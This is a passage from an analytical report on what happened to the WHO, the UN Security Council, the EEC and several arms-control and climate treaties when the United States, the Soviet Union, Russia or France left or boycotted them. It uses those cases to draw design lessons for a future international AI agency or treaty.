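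Inactive membership made returning easy. A government did not have to reapply, win an admission vote or ratify the constitution again. It could pay very little for services it had not used, while the WHO could maintain that nobody had ever left. But if a state expects a 95% discount on dues for the years it is away, those dues do little to deter it from leaving.

The WHO lost little money while the Soviet Union was away. The three Soviet republics owed £87,500 towards a budget of £1 million in 1949, but Russia had never paid its dues, according to *SOVIET LEAVES U.N. AGENCY*. The loss of Soviet medical expertise and political support probably mattered more, judging by what happened after the Soviet Union returned. In 1958 it proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the campaign's early years, describes months of diplomatic preparation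 before a WHO committee accepted the plans unanimously. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign might not have begun earlier if the Soviet Union had stayed, but the Soviet government could not have proposed it to the assembly while absent.

An AI agency could do the same by leaving out an exit clause and treating an absent state as inactive. The state would legally remain a member, but the agency would have no access to its data centres while it was away, and the Soviet absence lasted about seven years.

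### Whether the United States has legally left

The United States is the one member with an explicit right to leave. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations in full for the organization's current fiscal year. The other members accepted its ratification on these terms.

President Trump first used this right in 2020. The notice would have taken effect on 6 July 2021, and the United States could retract it until then (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*). Joe Biden retracted it when he took office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and the notice period ended three years before the next inauguration. A notice period would have to last about four years to guarantee that it included a presidential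 election. Even a period that long would not guarantee cooperation, because a government can stop paying as soon as it gives notice.

The United Nations, the depositary of the WHO's constitution, recorded that the withdrawal would take effect on 22 January 2026. On that day the administration announced that the withdrawal was complete, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). But the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which Cullinan puts at $260.6 million. The condition Congress set in 1948 seems, as worded, to require only one year's dues, but the United States had not paid those either.

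The other members were reluctant to discuss the American exit. Israel was the only member to speak about it when the WHO's 34-member executive board met in February 2026, and it argued that the matter was closed, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of the assembly agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues were still unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, said in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* that the WHO therefore still considers the United States a member until it pays.

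Under this position, the United States would complete its exit by paying what it owes. If it pays nothing, it formally remains a member, and a later president could presumably bring it back without joining again. Its dues would have been about $150 million a year from 2026. If the assembly applied the 1956 formula, the United States would owe about $7.5 million for each year of absence, though it might have to pay the older debt in full.

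### Which money disappeared

The WHO was badly exposed because most of its income was voluntary. Members' dues covered only 16% of its programme budget in 2020–21, according to WHO (2025). The United States was the largest source of both dues and voluntary contributions, and supplied about 18% of total funding. It was supposed to provide $750.9 million for 2024–25, including $490.3 million in voluntary contributions that the Biden administration had committed. According to Cullinan, the WHO confirmed that the US dues had not arrived, but its spokesperson did not comment on the voluntary contributions.

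The WHO decided not to ask the other members to cover the American dues. It calculated everyone's dues as if the United States were still paying its 22%, and planned to spend only the remaining 78%. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) calls this the "78% model". In May 2025 the assembly also approved a 20% rise in total dues. The table combines these calculations with Cullinan's figures.

| Money per year | 2025 | 2026 |
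|---|---|---|
| American dues | $130 million owed, unpaid | Left out of the budget |
| Other members' dues | $448 million | $537 million |
| China's part of those dues | $88 million | $138 million |
| American voluntary money | $245 million committed, payment unconfirmed | Halted by presidential order |

The rise in the other members' dues, about $90 million a year, would cover roughly 70% of the dues the United States had stopped paying. But members had agreed in 2022 to raise dues in stages so that they would supply half of the core budget by 2030–31, so much of the increase would probably have come anyway. If the United States had kept paying, total dues in 2026 would have been about $690 million.

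The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to the $4.2 billion confirmed in its own announcement. The percentage is relative to the original plan, not to previous spending. Other governments also contributed to the cut. Fidelity's *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth* describes a WHO memo, obtained by Reuters in March 2025, which shows that they were reducing their development spending too. The $751 million that the United States had been due to provide in 2024–25 equals about two-thirds of the $1.1 billion cut, while the $1.284 billion it gave in 2022–23 is more than the whole cut.

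Dues were easier to replace than voluntary money because the other members could raise them by formula in a single vote. But an exit can still disrupt dues, since the United States did not pay its dues. Relying on dues would let an AI agency spread a loss among all its members.

### Who filled the gap

No single donor replaced the United States. At the May 2025 assembly, governments and other donors pledged at least $210 million for the WHO's four-year strategy, on top of $1.7 billion already raised, according to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*. The funding gap in the reduced 2026–27 budget narrowed from $1.7 billion in May to $1.05 billion by the autumn, and by January 2026 the WHO had raised three-quarters of the budget. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported in August that Germany, another large donor, planned further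 cuts to its global health spending for 2027, with only a slight rise in its WHO dues.

China pays more than half of the increase in the other members' dues, mainly because the WHO follows the UN's scale of dues, which raised China's share from about 15% to 20%. According to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, China resisted the additional 20% rise in total dues. Since the WHO no longer counts on American money, China now owes about 26% of the dues the WHO expects to collect, a larger share than the United States had. A departure can therefore leave an institution more dependent on its next-largest member. If an AI agency capped each member's share of the dues, it would need to apply the cap again after every large exit.

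China also promised $500 million over five years, which Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong announced at the May 2025 assembly. Seventeen months later, nobody had found a record of any payment, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*. China may have paid something, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also describes its voluntary giving in 2025 as low. Even if China paid in full, $100 million a year would replace only about two-fifths of the voluntary money the United States had committed.

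### Whether others left

By the assembly of May 2026, only Argentina had followed the United States, giving notice of withdrawal in March 2025. Unlike the United States, it had not reserved a right to leave, and it based its claim to one on the Vienna Convention's default rules. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, advised members not to accept the notice as effective, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*.

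As in 1950, the assembly "noted" Argentina's letter, said it would always welcome the country's cooperation, and took no further action. BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the resolution used the same language as the one about the Soviet bloc. Paraguay had wanted the assembly to recognize the exit, which would have set a precedent for other members. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes hours of negotiation over the compromise.

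Argentina's departure costs the WHO only about $4 million a year, but it may matter more as an example of how a country can leave the WHO and keep selected parts of membership. Argentina is staying in the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as the WHO's regional office but has its own budget and members, and its ambassador promised to keep following the international rules on reporting outbreaks (Fletcher, *Argentina*, 2026). Think Global Health warns that other governments in the region may copy Argentina if regional membership proves to be enough. Israel told the WHO's executive board in February that it faced strong public calls to leave.

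A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship that had sailed from an Argentine port tested this arrangement early. Think Global Health argues that it was unclear which body Argentina had to notify, but a WHO official said in May that the organization was working "very closely" with Argentina. A government facing an outbreak has good reason to share information because it may need help, whereas a state with a lead in AI would have less reason to report a dangerous model to an agency it had left.

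### What went on, what shrank and what stopped

The WHO expected its staff, which numbered 9,401 in January 2025, to fall by 2,371 by the end of June 2026. Reuters and Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Cutting Up to 25% of Staff by June 2026*, both took these figures from a WHO presentation to its members. The WHO abolished 1,282 posts, and the other 1,089 people were retiring or leaving in other ways. Headquarters was to lose 28% of its staff. Later figures from one region support these projections. The WHO Regional Office for Africa reports that its staff fell 23% between January 2025 and July 2026, from 2,540 to 1,948.

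The WHO's staff numbers exclude consultants. It engaged more than 8,000 of them in 2024, almost as many as it had staff, and Fletcher found no figures on how many would remain. If the WHO kept most of them, it lost less working capacity than the staff cuts suggest, although consultants on short contracts may not replace the experience of permanent officials.

The remaining members continued to set standards and agree on policy. In May 2026 the assembly approved its first resolution on stroke, resolutions on medicine safety monitoring and precision medicine, and a ten-year strategy for emergency and surgical care, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. This work needs meetings and a modest number of experts, and the other members could do it without American money. Carrying out the resolutions may be harder, since several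 call for the WHO to give governments technical help.

That help has shrunk. In its latest results report, the WHO missed about half of the 121 targets it used to judge its secretariat. The shortfalls were worst in poor and emergency-prone places. The WHO attributes reduced staff capacity, limited technical support and slower programmes partly to financial pressure and its own reorganization. It would probably have missed some of the targets even if the United States had stayed, so the report does not measure the effect of the American exit.

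It is harder to establish which activities stopped completely. According to Devex's *WHO anticipates losing some 600 staff in Geneva*, Tedros told staff in 2025 that the WHO was ending some activities, scaling down others and keeping those closest to its mission. Dikanska (2026) reported in September, in *How will layoffs at WHO impact the fight against air pollution?*, that layoffs had raised concern about the WHO's work in that field, but a layoff may slow a programme without closing it.

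On 2 September 2026 Tedros said that the WHO was not in crisis, that it had balanced its budget after the American exit, and that there would be no second wave of budget cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). This can be true even though the WHO does less than before, because it balanced the budget largely by cutting staff and programmes. It has both survived and decayed by the definitions used for other institutions here.

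The pandemic agreement has advanced without the United States, but no country can sign it yet. Members adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of talks, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). They left one of the hardest questions to an annex, which is to set out how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits, such as vaccines. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex, which they had not done by the May 2026 assembly. They scheduled further talks for July.

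The remaining members could settle the general text without the United States, and the delay over the annex may not be due to its absence. But a system for sharing vaccines will be worth less if a country with a large pharmaceutical industry stays outside it. An AI treaty could face the same difficulty if its members agreed on general safety duties and then had to negotiate access to models held by a state that had left.

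## Case history: the Soviet boycott of the UN Security Council in 1950

In January 1950, the Soviet Union, already absent from the WHO, stopped attending the UN Security Council. It stayed in the UN and kept its permanent seat, which carries a veto. But its delegate had to be present to cast a veto, and during the boycott the other members approved the use of force against a Soviet ally. A great power could boycott the board of an AI agency in the same way, without giving notice of withdrawal.

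### From the walkout to the Korean War

The dispute was about who should represent China. The communists had won the civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic, but the Nationalist government, by then on Taiwan, still held China's permanent seat. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, first walked out when the Nationalist delegate took the chair, and called the session "a parody of a meeting", according to Time. Malik came back on 13 January to vote on a proposal to expel the Nationalist delegate and walked out again when the proposal failed, as *Soviets boycott United Nations Security Council* (2009) recounts. The Soviet government announced that it would not regard any decision as legal if the Nationalist delegate took part in it.

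The other members kept meeting and passed three resolutions by the end of May. On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea. The table gives the main votes, from the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950*.

| Date | Proposal | Yes–no–abstain | Soviet delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Expel the Nationalist delegate | 3–6–2 | Present | Rejected |
| 25 June | Resolution 82: North Korea must stop fighting and withdraw | 9–0–1 | Absent | Passed |
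| 27 June | Resolution 83: members should help South Korea repel the attack | 7–1–2 | Absent | Passed |
| 7 July | Resolution 84: members should put their forces under American command | 7–0–3 | Absent | Passed |
| 6 September | American draft against North Korea | 9–1–1 | Present | Vetoed |

Resolution 83 passed with seven votes in the Soviet Union's absence, while the September draft failed with nine because Malik was back to veto it. He had returned on 1 August, when it was the Soviet Union's turn to hold the Council's monthly presidency. He began by ruling that the Nationalist delegate did not represent China, but the delegate kept the seat. The Council met fourteen times that month and passed no resolutions.

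The United States then looked for a way around the veto. It asked the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, to consider what to do when the Council was deadlocked. Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, sponsored a joint draft, according to the United Nations' *Unión pro paz* (2008). The resulting resolution of 3 November, the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, including armed force, if the Council fails to act.

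The Assembly can only recommend such measures, and it has seldom used the resolution for its original purpose. *Uniting for Peace*, a review in Die Friedens-Warte fifty years later, found that the resolution had mainly served as the legal basis for calling emergency sessions. An AI agency could copy the idea by letting its full membership take up questions that deadlock its board, but a recommendation would not oblige a state to admit inspectors to a data centre.

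### Whether an absent member can block a decision

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a Council decision on anything except procedure then needed seven yes votes out of eleven, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that resolution 83 met neither requirement. He said it had only six valid votes, because the Nationalist delegate had no right to vote for China, and that two of the five permanent members, the Soviet Union and China, had been absent. Poland called the resolution "a non-binding opinion of six members", according to *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* (1950).

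The Soviet argument had some support in the Charter's wording and history. Sievers and Daws (2020) acknowledge in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* that the future permanent members gave the impression at the 1945 San Francisco conference that all five would have to vote yes. Some early legal commentators read Article 27(3) that way too.

But the Council had soon begun to treat abstentions differently, and the Soviet Union had helped start the practice. In April 1946 its delegate abstained on a resolution about Spain, explaining that a vote against it would prevent its adoption, and the resolution passed. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of the Council's voting practice, counts 64 apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained.

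Absence is harder to interpret as consent than abstention is, because a delegate who abstains is in the room and has chosen not to vote no. The precedents for absence were also weaker. The Soviet delegate had stayed away from meetings about Iran in 1946, but the other members had justified their decisions partly by calling them procedural. In 1948 the Council had counted an absent Ukrainian delegate as abstaining, but Ukraine had no veto. In 1950 the remaining members counted a permanent member's absence as an abstention on a question of war.

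Later law supports the validity of the resolutions passed during the boycott, though it deals more directly with abstention than with absence. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice accepted the Council's practice of not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto, reasoning that a member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". That reasoning could also apply to an absent member, which could have attended and voted no, but the court was not ruling on a boycott.

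The Council has also treated a permanent member that attends but does not vote as if it had abstained. *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote* (Sievers and Daws, 2024) counts 73 votes that the People's Republic of China did not take part in during the ten years after it took over China's seat in 1971. In 1973 the Council passed a resolution although four permanent members abstained and the fifth, China, did not take part.

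### Why the boycotter came back

If the Soviet reading had prevailed, staying away would have amounted to vetoing every substantive decision, and the Soviet Union could have held up the Council's work until it got its way on China. Under the rule the Council applied, the members who attended could make decisions without the Soviet Union, which could recover its veto only by returning.

This protection was limited because the Council, though it needed agreement only from the permanent members present, still needed seven yes votes from its eleven members. Five absences would have blocked any resolution. Resolutions 83 and 84 each passed with exactly seven yes votes, and would have failed if one supporter had joined the boycott. They would also have failed if the People's Republic had held China's seat and voted no, so the dispute over that seat, which had led to the Soviet boycott, also determined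 whether the Council could act without the Soviet Union.

A quorum rule can give absent or abstaining members more power, as it did at the ILO in 1977, when abstentions defeated the proposal to screen out political resolutions. An AI agency would be safer if its decisions required a fixed number of yes votes and its charter treated absence as abstention. On a board of fifteen that needed nine yes votes, no single state could block a decision by staying away, but any seven could. The fixed number would also prevent a few remaining members from acting in the agency's name.

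Stalin denied that the boycott had been a mistake. In a top-secret message for the Czechoslovak leader Klement Gottwald, *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague* (Stalin, 1950), he gave four reasons for it: to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the folly of American policy on China's seat, to make the Council's decisions illegitimate, and to let the American government use its majority to commit "more foolishness". He claimed to have achieved all four, because the United States was now tied down in Korea and distracted from Europe.

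The historian Donggil Kim, in *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War*, treats the letter as a guide to Stalin's reasoning. But Stalin wrote it two months after the Korean votes, to an ally who seems to have doubted the boycott, and he may have been presenting a blunder as a plan. Still, he had a chance to send Malik back before the vote on resolution 83 on 27 June. The Soviet translation of resolution 82, made from the text signed by the UN secretary-general, Trygve Lie (1950), is dated 26 June and has Stalin's name on its distribution list.

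Stalin said the Soviet Union returned partly to stop the United States from using the Council's flag to cover its aggression. He added that it might leave again if circumstances changed. A voting rule therefore gives a boycotter a reason to return, but not necessarily to cooperate, and a power that stays and obstructs can do more damage than an absent one.

### France's empty chair, 1965 to 1966

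Fifteen years later, the other members of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, also had a chance to make decisions while France was absent, but they mostly chose not to.

The EEC's six members were represented in a Council of Ministers. From 1 January 1966 the ministers were due to decide important matters, such as grain prices and trade agreements, by majority vote. In March 1965 the European Commission, the EEC's executive, proposed combining a new system of farm funding with a revenue of its own and more budgetary power for the European Parliament. France wanted only the farm funding. When the talks collapsed on 30 June, President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France's representatives and told ministers, "Our chair remains empty, every session is invalid." The philosopher and historian Luuk van Middelaar concludes in *Spanning the River* (2008) that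 de Gaulle had wanted a rupture to prevent majority voting.

The other five members had a strong legal case for carrying on without France. The historian Philip Bajon's *De Gaulle finds his "Master"* cites opinions by lawyers for the German government and the Commission that France was breaking EEC law, and that the five could take even decisions requiring unanimity in its absence. The five met as the Council on 13 July and declared the meeting valid. Yet van Middelaar finds that they took no major decisions during the boycott, and that France approved in writing those they did take.

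The other five members held back because they needed France. German officials concluded that there was no alternative to a community with France in it, and Belgium and Luxembourg feared that Germany would dominate a community of five. But France needed the others too. Its largest farmers' federation, worried about subsidies, urged its members to vote against de Gaulle, who won only 44% in the first round of the December presidential election. De Gaulle won the second round, and France accepted an invitation to talks in Luxembourg. When France then refused to take part in setting the 1966 budget, the others began preparing to adopt a budget without it. Bajon thinks this was probably the most dangerous moment of the crisis.

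In the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966, all six member states agreed to look for solutions that everyone could accept when very important national interests were at stake. France added that discussion must continue in such cases until the decision was unanimous. The others did not agree, and the text records the disagreement.

Bajon considers this closer to what the German foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, wanted than to what de Gaulle wanted, because the treaty was unchanged and voting remained legal. But in practice ministers seldom voted. Van Middelaar cites figures of six to ten votes between 1966 and 1974, compared with about 90 between 1980 and 1984. Governments formally invoked the compromise perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but the possibility that they would invoke it was enough to stall hundreds of Commission proposals. In 1982 the Council outvoted Britain, the first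 time it had overridden a member that openly claimed a veto.

This had other causes besides de Gaulle's boycott. Schröder also disliked binding states against their will, and by the end of the 1970s none of the nine member governments wanted to outvote another on a very important interest. Van Middelaar thinks the compromise strengthened the EEC by making room for national interests without breaking it up. Still, after staying away for about half a year, France returned to a Council that was in practice much more reluctant to outvote it.

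### What a vote without the absent power can achieve

The outcomes in 1950 and 1965 differed more because of what the remaining members needed than because of voting rules. In 1950 they needed soldiers, which the United States had. In 1965 they needed France to participate in a common market, and they could not make that happen by voting.

The United States might well have fought in Korea without the Council. In August Malik argued, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Ninetieth Meeting* (1950), that the American intervention had begun before any UN resolution. President Truman had ordered air and naval support for South Korea before the Council passed resolution 83, but after resolution 82 had asked members to assist the UN.

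The Council's approval did bring political support. *Abstention and Absence of a Permanent Member* lists 51 of the UN's then 59 members as having backed the first two Korean resolutions or acted on them by the end of July. Troops were harder to get. On 14 July the secretary-general asked certain members for more help, particularly ground forces, and by 26 July only 16 governments had replied. The United States eventually supplied most of the foreign troops. If the United States had been the absent power, the same seven votes would have achieved far less.

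An AI agency could be in either position, depending on what it wanted to do. If a great power boycotted its board, the other members could agree to stop selling that state advanced chips, provided they made the chips themselves. But a vote would not get inspectors into its laboratories. On that issue, the members would be in the position of France's partners, with a legal right to decide but a strong reason to make concessions.

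Acting without a great power can also make an institution look partisan. By the end of 1950, Chinese troops were fighting a UN force while their government's rival held China's seat at the UN. In 1951 the Assembly condemned Beijing by 44 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions. Egypt objected that the UN had not exhausted peaceful means, according to the United Nations yearbook for that year.

The People's Republic did not take its seat until 1971. Sievers and Daws note that it at first refused to vote on matters arising from decisions the Council had taken while the Nationalists held the seat. A great power that returned to an AI agency might likewise reject the safety rules adopted in its absence. The agency could ask the absent state for written approval, as France's partners did, but this would give the state much of the influence that the voting rule was meant to deny it.

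## Case history: treaties after the United States or Russia left

When France stayed away, its partners still had a council, a commission and a budget to hold them together. Many treaties have none of these, which may be why Heinkelmann-Wild found in 2021 that agreements held up less well than organizations after the United States left. Several of the best-known agreements that the United States or Russia has abandoned since 2001 are still in force, while others ended at once.

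| Agreement | Who left | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (emissions of rich countries) | United States, 2001, before ratifying | In force from 2005, with shrinking coverage |
| ABM Treaty (missile defences) | United States, 2002 | Ended |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (trade) | United States, 2017, before ratifying | Eleven others revised it; in force from 2018 |
| Iran nuclear deal | United States, 2018 | Iran broke the limits from 2019 |
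| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | United States, 2019 | Ended |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | United States, 2020; Russia, 2021 | In force among 32 others |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | United States, 2020 and 2026 | In force; nobody followed |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | Russia, 2023 | NATO members suspended it |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | Russia suspended it, 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

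Snidal's argument about sustaining groups suggests that a treaty survives if the remaining parties still gain from it without the country that left. This fits several of the cases, but the argument has to be modified somewhat to fit the others.

### Treaties between two powers

The ABM, INF and New START treaties limited the weapons of the United States and Russia, so none of them could continue after one side stopped taking part. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Withdrawal from one treaty can therefore cause another to fail if governments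 negotiated the two as parts of one bargain.

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, so the country that formally withdrew may have been the one following the rules. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but dropped the promise in August 2025.

New START's verification system broke down before the treaty ended. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. The United States responded to the suspension by no longer sharing data. The limits stayed in place for another three years, but neither country could inspect the other's compliance.

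New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing agreed since then limits any weapons. Russia had offered to keep the limits for longer, but the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Russian and Chinese leaders have since agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. RIA Novosti reported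 in November that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible.

An AI agreement that depended on the United States and China limiting their model training would be just as fragile. Fifty more members would not help much if only those two had anything to limit.

The length of the notice period matters more in such a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months, shorter than the ABM Treaty's six. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was starting to build one. That may make governments more willing to join, but it would also give the other members only four months to respond if one of the leading states left.

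### How an exit creates new vetoes

A treaty among many states usually takes effect only after enough of them ratify it. A high threshold assures each government that it will not have to follow the rules while its main competitors ignore them. It also gives large states a veto. If the threshold is a share of something, such as emissions or income, a state can block the treaty when:

its share > 100% − threshold − share of the states that have already refused

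To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% of the group's total, less than the 45% needed for a veto, so the protocol could take effect without it. The timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* mistakenly describes the threshold as 55% of global emissions.

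The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol in March 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, which was 8.9 points more than needed. Russia accounted for 17.4%, so it now had a veto. Australia's refusal in 2002 reduced the margin to 6.8 points. Japan, with 8.5%, could then have blocked the protocol too, but it had just ratified.

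Russia benefited from this. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Neither side published a formal agreement to trade the membership terms for ratification, but the timing and Putin's remark make such a trade likely.

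Russia also hoped to sell emission allowances. The protocol let it emit as much as it had in 1990, and its emissions had fallen far below that level when Soviet industry collapsed. The American exit made the protocol less valuable to Russia, because the United States would probably have been the largest buyer, but it also made Russia's ratification more valuable to others.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) had a much higher threshold. To take effect, it needed ratification by all twelve signatories, or by at least six that together produced at least 85% of the group's GDP in 2013. The United States accounted for about 60%, so the treaty could not take effect after President Trump abandoned it in January 2017.

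After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries wrote a new treaty that incorporated most of the old text. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had demanded and half of which covered intellectual property. Suspending the provisions instead of deleting them made them easier to restore if the United States came back. The eleven also dropped the income threshold for the treaty to take effect and required six ratifications instead. They signed in March 2018, and the treaty took effect that December. All eleven have since ratified it, and Britain joined in 2024.

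| Agreement | Ratifications needed | American share | States with a veto at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, with 55% of rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | 36% | None |
| Original TPP | Six states, with 85% of members' income | About 60% | United States, Japan |
| Revised TPP | Six states | Not a member | None |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states, with 55% of world emissions | About 18% | None |
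| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | One of the 44 | All 44 |

For an AI treaty, computing power would be a natural measure for setting the threshold at which the treaty takes effect. If the ratifying states had to hold 55% of the world's total, any state with more than 45% could block the treaty. Requiring a certain number of states instead would avoid this, but the treaty could then take effect without any member that trained frontier models. The drafters would have to decide whether they preferred no treaty or one that left most of the problem unaddressed.

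A threshold for entry into force protects members only until the treaty takes effect. If a country leaves later, the treaty normally stays in force, even if its membership no longer meets the threshold. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 instead let a member exceed its own limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the other members could then make proportionate increases. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let members raise their training limits when a rival left, while keeping inspections. It could also start a race that inspectors would only record.

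### Kyoto's shrinking coverage

The Kyoto Protocol survived, but it covered a shrinking share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Developing countries, including China and India, never had targets. Even with the United States, the protocol's limits would have applied to less than two-fifths of global emissions in 2010. The countries that took part throughout its first period, from 2008 to 2012, produced only about a quarter.

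Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, arguing that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but refused emissions targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The remaining targets covered about 14% of world emissions. The amendment setting these targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

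The American exit reduced Kyoto's coverage by roughly 14 percentage points, and later departures reduced it by about 10 more. Those departures came a decade after the American exit, so a study covering only the first few years would miss them. They also had other causes, especially the rapid growth of China's emissions, but Canada's complaint was partly about the American absence.

The Kyoto Protocol's record on compliance looks much better than its record on coverage. Every country that took part in the whole first commitment period met its target, although some had to buy credits and others had lost much of their heavy industry. Meanwhile, world emissions kept rising. For an AI agency too, the share of frontier computing power that its inspectors could reach would be more informative than its members' record of compliance.

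### The Paris Agreement through two exits

The Paris Agreement asks nearly every country to set its own target, so it began without Kyoto's gap in coverage. It also slowed early exits. No party could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect in November 2016, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017 but could not complete it until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, so it was formally absent for 107 days.

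The Paris Agreement's three-year delay slowed only the first US withdrawal. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, he had to give only a year's notice, as at the WHO, so the exit took effect early in his term. An AI treaty with the same delay would have some protection while it was new and weak, but much less after that.

By January 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the agreement. Argentina, whose president had talked of leaving, instead submitted a new climate pledge in November, two years late, and sent a delegation to the annual summit in Antalya. But the pledge loosened Argentina's limit on emissions (Avramow 2026, *Falta de ambición*). Because the agreement lets each government set its own target, one that wants to do less has little need to leave.

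Most of the other parties have kept making pledges. According to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, more than 130 of them had submitted new pledges by late March 2026, covering close to 75% of the world's energy-related emissions, but these pledges do not speed up the cuts promised for 2030.

The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if every government carried out its pledge, and estimated that the American exit would add about 0.1°C. Borenstein (2026) writes in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that the 2026 report raises the projection to 2.6°C and attributes the increase to the exit and to revised estimates of past emissions. The increase is probably largely the 0.1°C that the programme forecast in 2025 and has now included in its projection.

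Projected warming under existing policies alone stayed at 2.8°C. The exit therefore seems to have cancelled a promise that the United States was not on course to keep, though progress elsewhere could be hiding some damage. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the total increase in countries where emissions grew. According to the report, the causes were electricity demand and a revival of coal, which might have happened even if the United States had stayed in the agreement. Every other large economy cut its emissions or slowed their growth. That is a good sign, but one year is too short to test the simulation by Sælen and colleagues, in which most of the damage from other countries' responses came much later.

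Funding has held up less well. Gabbatiss (2026) calculated in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public funding pledged to help developing countries deal with climate change fell by more than 70% in 2026. Since the United States had already cancelled its commitments, other donors probably account for much of the fall. They may be following its example or responding to the same budget pressures.

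The Antalya summit was the second in a row without an American delegation. The Turkish and Australian organizers proposed an overall pact, but the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels and finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments adopted many smaller decisions, most of them limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries backed a target of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035.

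Experts disagree about whether American absence helps such talks. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council expects better results without an American delegation that would only have obstructed the talks. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, replies that the United States often brokered compromises and that agreement may now be harder. The failure in Antalya fits Biniaz's view better, but earlier summits also failed when the United States took part.

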